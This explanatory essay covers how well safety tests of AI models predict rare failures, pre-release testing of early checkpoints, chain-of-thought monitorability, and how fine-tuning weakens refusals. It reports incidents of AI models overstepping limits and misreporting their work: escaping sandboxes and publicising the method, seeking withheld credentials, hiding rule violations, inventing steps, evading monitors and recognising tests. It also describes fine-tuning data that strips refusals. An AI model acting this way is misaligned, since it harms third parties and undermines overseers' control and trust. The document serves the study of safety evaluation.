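A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how likely a model is to fail. A model that refuses a request 60% of the time and one that refuses it 99.9999% of the time can both pass a single test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measured the chance of failure on each query, called its elicitation probability. They used the queries most likely to cause failure to predict how likely failure would be in a much larger set.

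The tester first estimates the elicitation probability *p* for each of a few hundred queries, either by sampling many answers or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer. The tester then converts each *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and keeps the ten highest. Extreme-value theory, which engineers use to plan for record floods, predicts a regular pattern in the tail of many distributions. For these scores, the pattern would be a straight line if the tester plots each score against the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten points and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

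On such a line, −log *p* for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose it halves, from 16 for the worst query in 100 to 8 for the worst in 1,000. The chances of failure on those two queries are then e⁻¹⁶, about 1 in 9 million, and e⁻⁸, about 1 in 3,000. A tester who sampled one answer per query would almost certainly see no failures in either set. Yet the same line predicts a failure chance of about 1 in 55 for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 1 in 7 for the worst of 100,000.

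To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For two Claude models and the corresponding base models, they made predictions from small subsets of the queries and compared them with the results on larger subsets. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across the settings they tried, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

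Another experiment, with no attacker, tested an assistant under 100,000 different standing instructions, using multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The predicted worst-case probability was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

A forecast that is usually right to within a factor of ten is much weaker than an upper bound with a known error rate. The forecast depends on ten data points, and Jones and colleagues give no margin of error for it. They tested extrapolations of up to about a thousandfold, but a developer with 1,000 test queries and a billion real ones would have to extrapolate a millionfold. The method is better suited to warning a developer that a failure is likely to appear than to certifying that it won't.

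### Searching where the failures are

Testers can also save effort by choosing inputs on which the model is likely to fail. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), named for 99.999% accuracy, used templates made from school maths problems, with blanks for the names and numbers. Each template produced about 100,000 different problems. The failures clustered heavily. In a template about juggling balls, 82% of the errors made by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, involved the fraction 2/7.

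Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error one-tenth that size takes about 10 million random tests. Kim and colleagues reduced the number with importance sampling, in which the tester oversamples failure-prone inputs and then corrects for it. If problems with 2/7 make up 1% of the full set but 50% of the sample, each failure on one of them counts as one-fiftieth of a failure.

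To learn which inputs to oversample, they used the cross-entropy method. They started with random problems, noted which names and numbers appeared in the failures, and made those values more likely in the next batch. After ten rounds, they drew the final sample from the adjusted mix, except for 10% to 50% that they took from the original mix so that no kind of problem disappeared entirely.

The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template. Most savings were above a factor of 2, but there was almost no saving for the same model on another template, where its errors were more common and more scattered. The estimates also distinguished between three models that were all more than 99.9% accurate on one template, with failure rates ranging from 0.025% to 0.061%.

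The factor of 156 depends on an unusual definition of failure. Kim and colleagues took 16 answers to each problem and counted a failure only when the majority vote was wrong, which removes sporadic errors and leaves the repeatable ones. With four answers instead of 16, the saving on the same template fell to a factor of 1.06. Safety testing can't ignore sporadic errors, because a harmful answer can hurt the user who receives it even if the model might have refused on the other 15 tries.

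The search also needs some failures to guide it. When a million tests produced none, Kim and colleagues could report only the Clopper-Pearson interval, which was 0 to 0.00053% at 99% confidence. A maths template also comes with a list of blanks to fill, but nobody has such a list for everything that bank customers might type. Testers could build one for a narrower set of messages, such as fraud attempts that vary by language, pretext and type of account.

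### Asking the same question many times

Broadwater's Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing draws on the stress testing of electronics. It repeats each prompt many times to measure how much a model's answers vary. Broadwater gave four models the same 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. At the setting with the least randomness, each model answered every prompt 100 times.

Two of the models had looked almost equally safe in a benchmark-style test with three answers per prompt. GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 out of 1 and Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978. But from the repeated answers, Broadwater estimated 7,821 failures per 100,000 uses for GPT-OSS-20B and 19,504 for Gemma.

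Some difference besides repetition probably contributed to the contrast between the two runs. An average over three answers per prompt is noisier than an average over 100, but there is no reason for it to be systematically higher. Under the benchmark's own scoring rules, Gemma's repeated answers average about 0.88, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap between that and 0.978.

The totals also depend on what counts as a failure. Most of GPT-OSS-20B's failures were gibberish, and most of Gemma's were answers that avoided the harmful request without explicitly refusing it. If only harmful answers count, the estimates fall to 1,262 and 5,361.

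Repeating prompts is most useful for finding those that a model usually, but not always, handles safely. For all four models, the share of prompts with no failures was lower in the repeated test. But 9,000 answers to 90 prompts aren't 9,000 independent tests of how the model handles new prompts. If all 9,000 answers had been safe, the upper bound on the average failure rate for those 90 prompts would be about 0.03%. For new prompts of the same kind, it could be as high as 3.3%, the same as for 90 tests without a failure, because the model may fail every time on some prompts and never on others.

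### Agents that keep trying

Some harms require an AI agent to complete several steps, such as renting a server, installing a copy of itself and earning money to pay the bill. Complete successes may be too rare to measure, so evaluators often divide the task into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state at each one, and check whether it reaches the next. The agent has a clean record in such a test if it fails every attempt.

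Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, asked what a record of this kind establishes about an agent that can try again and again. (A checkpoint in their title is a point in the task where the agent's progress is safe, not a saved model.) The answer depends on what the agent loses when it fails. Let *k* be the number of milestones, *p* the chance of passing each one, and *B* the total number of attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one. When *p* is small, there are two simple extremes:

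- If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs an unbroken run of *k* successes. Its chance of finishing is about *Bp*ᵏ.
- If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only *k* successes in total. Its chance is about (*Bp*)ᵏ/*k*!.

They applied this reasoning to published tests of two early Gemini models, each of which had failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. If a model's pass rate is the same at every milestone, its 40 failures are consistent with a rate of up to 8.8% at 97.5% confidence, because 0.912⁴⁰ is about 2.5%. The chance of four successes in a row is then at most 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. If each failure erases all progress, this limit keeps the agent's chance of finishing below 1% for 169 attempts, or 185 with a sharper computer-assisted calculation. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the chance is guaranteed to stay below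 1% for only 10 attempts.

The difference grows with the number of attempts. To show that an agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing four milestones in a million attempts, evaluators need about 1,200 clean tests if failures erase all progress, but about 16 million if they erase none. An agent that can save files and notes may lose very little when an attempt fails, so evaluators shouldn't assume that failures erase all progress.

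Even the larger number relies on multiplying the pass rates of separate milestones, and a hidden common cause can make the result badly wrong. Suppose the agent's set-up makes every step succeed in 1% of campaigns and every step fail in the rest. Tests of two milestones, each from a fresh start, would show a 1% pass rate for both. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.01% chance of passing both milestones in one campaign, but the true chance is 1%.

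The calculation also assumes that the agent can't skip a milestone or find another route, and that it never does better in a real campaign than it did from the prepared states. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the link between measured and deployment pass rates the transport assumption, and stress that the milestone tests don't check it. They cite earlier work in which milestone-based estimates could fall below an agent's actual success rate.

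### What breaks the bound while the model stays the same

Even with frozen weights, the bound holds only for the inputs and conditions that the tests sampled. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than another, and that engineers had no way to convert a reliability figure measured in one environment into a figure for another.

Suppose that 2% of the bank's customers write in a language that the testers left out. The 3,000 clean tests provide no statistical evidence about those customers, so the overall failure rate could be as high as about 2.1%. Another 3 million clean tests from the same mix would lower that upper limit only to 2%. A few thousand clean tests in the missing language would lower it much further.

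If the testers covered every kind of message but in the wrong proportions, they can still adjust the bound. When no kind of message is more than ten times as common in use as in the tests, the true failure rate is at most ten times *p*, so a bound of 0.1% becomes 1%. To make this adjustment, the company must know something about the deployment distribution, perhaps from a trial with a small group of customers. Jones and colleagues point out that data from such a trial won't capture later changes. A model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them also creates a mismatch between testing and deployment, even if the test messages are representative.

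People who search for failures create a harder problem, because they choose inputs based on the model's earlier answers. If the failure rate is 0.1%, an attacker who draws attempts at random from the company's own test distribution has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries. A real attacker will probably do better by keeping the wording that almost worked and changing the rest.

More random tests won't show how long a skilled attacker would need to make the model fail. Testers learn more by searching for failures themselves, with tools and time like the attacker's, but the result applies only to the search they ran. Jones and colleagues note that an automated search can miss failures when it explores the wrong kind of attack, and can also find failures so rare that no user would encounter them.

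Correlation between prompts is easier to fix. If the company had produced its 3,000 messages by asking a model to reword 30 originals, the results might contain little more information than 30 tests. In the worst case, where all versions of a message pass or fail together, the upper bound would be 9.5% instead of 0.1%. In that case, adding new messages from independent sources would help, but adding more rewordings of the same 30 wouldn't.

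A session in which an agent takes 200 actions should count as one test, not 200, because the later actions depend on the earlier ones. Even if the actions were independent, a failure rate of 0.1% per action would mean at least one failure in 18% of such sessions. Testers who want to make a claim about sessions need to sample whole sessions, with the same tools, memory and opportunities to retry that the agent will have in use. They can make up for the smaller number of tests by running more sessions, but this is expensive. If one session costs $20 to run and check, 3,000 clean sessions cost $60,000, and the 3 million needed to show a failure rate below one in a million cost $60 million.

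Finally, the bound counts only the failures that someone notices. People can't read 3 million answers, so testers usually have another model judge them. If the judge misses half of all failures at random, a record with no flagged failures supports a bound of 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*, and doubling the number of tests restores the original bound. But if the judge misses every failure of a certain kind, such as disclosures written in code, more tests won't reveal them. A judge that wrongly flags 1 safe answer in 1,000 also produces 3,000 false alarms in 3 million tests, and someone has to review them before calling the record clean.

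Testers can measure the judge's mistakes by giving it answers that people have labelled. Broadwater manually reviewed 100 of 72,620 judgements, enough to reveal common errors but not rare ones. The rule of three also applies to the judge, so testers need about 300 known failures, all of which it must catch, to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of failures. Those known failures have to resemble the ones the model would produce.

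## Can tests of an early or smaller model predict the fully trained one?

Developers of the largest models often start testing before training is finished, because some tests take weeks. Outside testers may then report on a snapshot that the public will never use. To apply their findings to the released model, the developer has to predict how the rest of training will change the snapshot.

### Why developers test before training ends

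A developer that finds a serious fault only in the final checkpoint has to repair or discard a model that took months to train. Finding the fault halfway through lets the developer stop the run and save the remaining cost. Early results also give the developer more time to build safeguards.

Some dangers exist before release. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, mentions models that take unexpected actions inside the company, models that deceive their evaluators, and models whose weights a skilled adversary might steal during training. Misuse by people with few resources usually becomes a serious concern only after a wide release, so tests for it can come later.

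According to the same report, automated benchmark comparisons take days. Testing whether a model removes a particular obstacle to serious harm, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skills, takes a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results are worrying. The EU Code of Practice calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks, but outside testers have usually had less. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the durations that developers and testers have published, including the following examples.

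| Model and release date | Outside tester | Documented time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of work, starting 4 weeks before release |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
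| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, with two pre-release checkpoints |

Many developers don't publish how long testing lasted, so these cases may not be typical. Testers given a short window may also reach no conclusion. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24 and another on January 26, and Anthropic released the model on February 5. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time.

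Starting earlier would give testers more time, but the model would be less finished. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a benchmark may reveal little about an early model before fine-tuning. For example, a base model that responds to a chemistry question with more chemistry questions may still be capable of answering it.

### Leaving a margin for later gains

A developer can test the exact model it will release, or it can test an earlier or weaker one and require a safety buffer, a margin wide enough to cover whatever the model gains afterwards.

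Let *T* be the score at which a capability becomes dangerous and *s* the tested snapshot's score. Let *e* be the most that better prompting or tools could add to that score, and *g* the most that the remaining training could add. The buffer is wide enough if

*s* + *e* + *g* < *T*

Suppose experts set *T* at 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and the snapshot scores 35%. If *e* is 5 points and *g* is 10, the finished model should score at most 50%, which is below *T*, so the developer can continue. But if an earlier model gained 25 points over the same stretch of training, 10 is too low for *g*, and the developer needs to test again before training ends.

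Anthropic's first safety policy, published in 2023, relied on a buffer, and Google DeepMind said it would do the same. OpenAI's policy at the time leaned towards testing the model itself. But before releasing o1, an early reasoning model, in December 2024, OpenAI ran its catastrophic-risk tests on what it called a near-final checkpoint, and the released version had more post-training. OpenAI argued that the earlier results still applied because the base model was the same and the changes were incremental, mainly better formatting and instruction following.

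Outside evaluators were in a similar position. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British government institutes that evaluated the model before release, said they tested "a version of" o1.

OpenAI's argument was reasonable but incomplete, as OpenAI gave no measured value for *g*. Instruction following also affects capability scores, since an agent that forgets a requirement or garbles its answer fails tasks it could otherwise do. On some capability tests, the near-final checkpoint even scored below o1-preview, a weaker model that OpenAI had released three months earlier. Those scores were a poor guide to the released model's maximum capability.

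Capability can also fall late in training, as it did after METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2. A buffer still works then, although it may lead the developer to add protections that the final model doesn't need.

### What developers can forecast from smaller models

Developers can forecast one quantity very well, the pretraining loss. For each token in a text that the model hasn't seen, they take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so better predictions mean a lower loss. Across models trained by the same recipe, it follows a scaling law, roughly

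*L* = *E* + *aC*^(−*b*)

where *C* is the amount of computation and *E* is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove. Developers fit *E*, *a* and *b* to a series of small models and extend the curve. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted GPT-4's average success on a set of programming problems, using models with at most one thousandth.

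Particular capabilities are much harder to forecast. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the losses of the company's models on a fixed internal dataset. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose only from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the later model.

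Pachocki writes that nobody could tell beforehand which capabilities would appear at which loss. He expects more to appear at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them today. A safety buffer can't help with a danger that has no test, because there is no *s* to add it to.

A smooth improvement can look like a jump when a task has many steps. If a model completes each of 20 steps 80% of the time, and its failures are independent, it finishes the whole task about 1% of the time. At 95% per step it finishes 36% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 82% of the time. Testers who record only completed tasks would see almost no success from the first model. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers who give partial credit or split a hard task into component skills, which would reveal the 80% success rate on each step. This works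 only for tasks that someone has thought of and knows how to split.

Pretraining loss also doesn't capture most of what happens in post-training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this objection in December 2026, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. He compared models' pretraining losses with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

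| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher on capability than GPT-4o, though their losses are almost the same. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 or o3, but a lower capability score than o1 or o3. Capability scores also rose from 130 to 140 across three Claude Sonnet models with nearly identical losses. If a developer had tested GPT-4o and left a 15-point buffer for further training, o1 would have slightly exceeded it and o3 would have exceeded it by 7 points. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Pachocki acknowledges that written reasoning greatly increases capability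 without lowering the loss.

Some measures of propensity also follow a trend with size. Kaplan cited automated misalignment scores from recent Anthropic system cards, where lower is better. The scores fall from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, a small model, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Someone who had seen the first three might have guessed the fourth. But Kaplan also noted that the models are increasingly aware of being tested, which makes the trend harder to interpret. A larger model that recognises more of the tests could score better without behaving better in ordinary use.

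### How one safety property changed during training

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers use monitors to check this text for signs of misbehaviour. The method fails if a model can do the dangerous part of its reasoning without writing it down, or can write something misleading. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied both possibilities at OpenAI. They measured how well models solve problems without written reasoning, and how well they can shape their written reasoning on request, an ability researchers call controllability.

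Different parts of development affect the two measures. Models with a lower pretraining loss reason better without writing out their steps, and some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase controllability. Wang and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up.

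A developer can therefore learn something about the first measure from the base model, before post-training begins. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that a base model's loss correlates strongly with what the fine-tuned model can do without written reasoning. This is one of the better examples of an early measurement predicting a safety-relevant property of the finished model.

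Controllability has been much less predictable. In March 2026, researchers at OpenAI and several universities released more than 14,000 tests of it. In one, a model must answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that most of the models tested succeeded less than 10% of the time. Larger open models did better than smaller ones, but reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers cut the success rate by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI called the low scores good news for monitoring.

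Later models reversed the trend. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Anyone who had concluded in March that more reinforcement learning makes models less able to control their reasoning would have wrongly expected the rate to fall. The March result came partly from open models, so the effect may depend on the kind of reinforcement learning a developer uses.

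It is less clear how much monitoring has suffered. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared controllability with the success of actual monitors across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the control task and the monitoring test. Инк, a Russian business magazine, reports that in some of OpenAI's trials, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect proxies.

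Other propensities changed in opposite directions between the same two models. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra triggered about half as many of the more serious misalignment warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. But in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cybersecurity work, Astra went beyond its authorised task and completed an attack on a third party's software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. This behaviour became much rarer when the researchers stated explicitly that anything not listed was forbidden. A developer who forecast alignment as a single quantity would have missed one of these changes.

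### The early versions of Claude Mythos Preview

The most detailed public account of what early testing can miss concerns Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic saw signs during training that the model would be unusually capable. Staff could start using snapshots of earlier models as soon as routine tests during training suggested they were ready. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic held the first usable version back from its internal coding agents for 24 hours while a small group examined it.

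The group ran about a dozen checks in parallel. In an automated audit, another AI played out many scenarios with the model and looked for bad behaviour. The researchers also ran a version of the audit in which they suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test. In other checks, they gave the model a week's worth of real prompts from internal coding work, tested whether it was underperforming on purpose, and tried to persuade it to steal its own weights.

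The model refused to steal them, even under pressure. The reviewers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but they found that the model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without alerting a monitor, and that it sometimes misrepresented its work, for example by inventing steps it hadn't carried out. They recommended going ahead, and staff began using the model on February 24, 2026.

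Over the following weeks, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents. In one test, a researcher's simulated user told the model to break out of a restricted computer and send a message. It did so, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. In other cases, early versions looked for passwords and other credentials that staff had deliberately withheld, published internal material against a user's wishes, or shut down colleagues' evaluation jobs along with the one they had been told to stop. A few times, they broke a rule and tried to hide it. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its assigned tasks by unacceptable means, and found no sign that it was pursuing a separate goal.

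The company says it didn't know how risky these versions were when it let staff use them. Monitoring during training had shown the model exploiting flaws in its tasks, but nobody could tell how this would carry over to real work. The automated audits could not easily reproduce the long sessions on networked computers in which the worst behaviour occurred. The small group given access could try only a limited variety of situations, and the 24-hour deadline encouraged it to look for the most blatant problems.

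The incidents were also rare. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the model's responses, and clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 responses, a random sample of 3,000 has only a 26% chance of containing it. Ruling out cover-ups at a rate of one in a million would take 3 million transcripts without one, far more than the tens or hundreds of thousands of targeted transcripts that Anthropic's alignment assessment generated. Targeting helps only if someone has guessed what kind of situation causes the behaviour.

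The propensity tests produced reassuring results, so low rates aren't the whole explanation. On every assessment that isolated the model's propensities and decisions, all the versions of Mythos Preview that Anthropic had used looked less risky than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic still believes this was correct, and attributes the greater danger to the model's capabilities and the new uses that staff found for it.

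The expected harm from a model depends on how many opportunities it has to misbehave, how often it takes them, and how much damage it does each time. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one, but staff give it ten times as many unsupervised tasks and each failure does five times as much damage, the expected harm is 25 times as high. A propensity test measures the drop in how often the model misbehaves. The tenfold increase in tasks results from decisions people make after the test, partly because the test went well.

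Anthropic changed the training several times in response to the incidents. None of the severe incidents involved the final version, and Anthropic's monitoring found no clear cover-ups by it. The final version still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake, and staff most often complained that it continued when it should have stopped to ask. It also occasionally shared confidential material with colleagues through web pages that outsiders could open.

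There are two reasons for caution about the improvement. Staff had used the final version for only part of the six weeks before Anthropic published these results, so it had less time to cause a rare incident. In about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, Anthropic also found internal evidence that the model considered whether it was being tested. The company judged this low enough for the tests to remain informative when combined with other evidence. It had not applied this detection method to earlier models, so nobody knows whether 29% is an increase.

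### Faults that developers found in time

An early test can also reveal a fault that the developer then removes. In 2025, Apollo Research found that an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 schemed and deceived much more readily than earlier models, and therefore advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally. Anthropic had seen similar behaviour and attributed much of the problem to a fault it had not yet corrected, which was that the snapshot obeyed harmful standing instructions too readily. Apollo's tests included instructions to pursue a goal at all costs. Anthropic expanded its own tests of deception and judged the final model roughly in line with others already in use.

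Apollo's result predicted the released model poorly because Anthropic acted on it. An early warning that leads to a successful repair always looks like a false alarm when only the snapshot and the final version are compared. But the repair creates a new model, and the claim that it worked needs its own evidence. Here that evidence came mainly from Anthropic, since Apollo's published findings concerned the early snapshot.

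*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI had to repair when it was already in internal use. The model, which could work on one problem for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry, showed some behaviour that its pre-deployment tests had not captured. In one task, staff told the model to report its results only on the company's internal chat, while the rules of a public benchmark told participants to post them online. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment, then posted the results online. Earlier models had given up at that step. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

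In another task, the model worked around a scanner that was blocking it from using a credential. Each step could look acceptable alone, so a monitor that examined actions one at a time could miss the purpose of the sequence.

OpenAI suspended access and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained this one to remember them better. It also added a monitor that reviews a session as a whole and can pause it. When researchers replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. The company restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

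These cases partly support early testing. Anthropic and OpenAI found serious problems before the wider public could use the models, and had time to change the models. But the worst problems in Mythos Preview and OpenAI's long-running model appeared during monitored use, after both models had passed the tests meant to precede it. Employees' work supplied the long sessions and variety that the tests lacked, but it also exposed the companies' own systems, and in OpenAI's case a public website, to those problems.

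A developer can use such failures to build its next tests. OpenAI found that when a model improved on tests derived from real incidents, it also behaved more safely in later use. This is direct evidence that a test can predict behaviour in use when it resembles the work closely enough. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praises the company for taking the model offline and publishing the details, but doubts that it fixed the cause. If a model will break restrictions whenever that helps it finish a task, it may try other methods even after being trained not to use the known ones. Replaying past incidents can't show whether the cause was fixed, because the replays contain only methods that OpenAI already knows about. New kinds of long task would be a better test.

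### Using smaller runs to decide about a larger one

In August 2026, OpenAI applied the same reasoning during training, slowing the release of Astra, a model still in development, after early evidence suggested it might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) called this possibly the first time a leading developer had held back its own model over such concerns. Separately, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services.

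According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened their training environments. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, and in the meantime trained and tested at a smaller scale to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that by November the company had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and that it now requires a safety review before a model moves to a new stage of use.

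The pause meant that OpenAI no longer treated training as safe. Its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluation in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. It adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the models it monitors.

Smaller runs can give good evidence about the parts of training that stay the same at larger scale. If a training task rewards a model for tampering with its own score, a small model may discover this too, and the developer can fix the task before the large run begins. Engineers can also use small runs to check, at low cost, that the monitors raise an alarm and staff respond in time.

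Small runs provide much weaker evidence about behaviour that requires more skill or persistence than a small model has. OpenAI's earlier models faced the same conflict between the internal chat and the public benchmark, but they stopped trying when the restricted environment blocked them. A test of whether they posted their results online would therefore have found nothing wrong.

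## Does safe behaviour survive further fine-tuning?

The hypothetical bank in the earlier example trained its assistant on ordinary telephone transcripts, and the assistant became less reliable at refusing harmful requests, even though the transcripts contained none. Researchers have seen the same effect in real models since 2023. They have also found models whose safe behaviour hardly changed after fine-tuning, and they can only partly explain the difference.

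### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They sent each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, 30 for each of 11 uses that the companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share that scored 5.

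Someone who wanted to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals could do so for less than 20 cents. Fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. More surprisingly, one pass of fine-tuning on either Alpaca or Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers, weakened the safety of both models.

| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
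|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Fine-tuning weakened refusals most for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. This held for both models and every harmless dataset. A customer who retests a fine-tuned model on only a few kinds of request could therefore miss the ones that changed most.

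### What the training asks the model to change

Newer models have sometimes lost much less safety after fine-tuning on the same kind of data. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models with 3 to 8 billion weights on 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. The models then had average harmfulness scores between 1.00 and 1.13, on the same 1-to-5 scale, on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, had scored 1.01 before fine-tuning.

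Wang and colleagues then produced a different set of harmless data that seriously damaged the model's safety. They reasoned that the content of the examples matters less than how much the model's behaviour must change to fit them. Training a model to answer a request for a weapon that it would otherwise refuse pushes it from refusing to answering. Training it to give a normal answer to a harmless question that it wrongly refuses pushes it in the same direction. The model might learn only to answer that kind of question, or it might learn to refuse less in general.

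The SafeOff dataset consists of ordinary instructions rewritten one token at a time, with their answers left unchanged. At each step, a search favoured words that read naturally and made the model more likely to respond "I can't fulfill that request." One rewritten instruction asks for the differences between "these two malicious computer programs", and its answer is a textbook explanation of viruses and worms. Llama Guard, a model that screens text for harmful content, flagged none of the finished examples. Llama 3.1 8B refused 34.2% of the rewritten instructions before training on them and 1.9% afterwards.

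It stopped refusing some harmful questions as well as harmless ones. The table gives each model's average harmfulness on AdvBench after training on three kinds of data.

| Model | Ordinary Alpaca | SafeOff | Openly harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.04 | 2.56 | 4.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.13 | 2.82 | 4.64 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.00 | 2.08 | 4.59 |

On two other benchmarks, HarmBench and SorryBench, the SafeOff models scored between 1.92 and 2.78, compared with 1.08 to 1.69 after training on ordinary Alpaca. These are large increases, but the models did not become fully harmful. After SafeOff training, 94% of Llama 3.1 8B's AdvBench answers contained no refusal phrase, yet the average score of 2.82 means that many of those answers gave little help, so counting only refusals would overstate the damage.

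The bank's staff would probably not notice such a change in everyday use. The damaged Llama model refused 3.5% of 200 ordinary instructions, almost the same as the 3.0% before training.

A smaller experiment helps explain when fine-tuning on harmless requests makes a model more likely to answer harmful ones. Wang and colleagues inserted alarming keywords into harmless requests and kept the normal answers. They varied the number and position of the keywords, then measured how many AdvBench requests Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse after training.

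| Keywords | Training requests refused beforehand | Harmful requests not refused afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Four, all at the end | 94% | 5% |
| Four, scattered | 91% | 69% |
| One, at a random position | 33% | 11% |

When the keywords always come at the end, the model can learn to ignore words in that position without changing the rest of its behaviour. It can't do this when the keywords are scattered. The harm spread widely only when the model had refused most of the training requests and had no easy way to tell them apart from other requests. Wang and colleagues ran each combination once, so only the large differences are informative.

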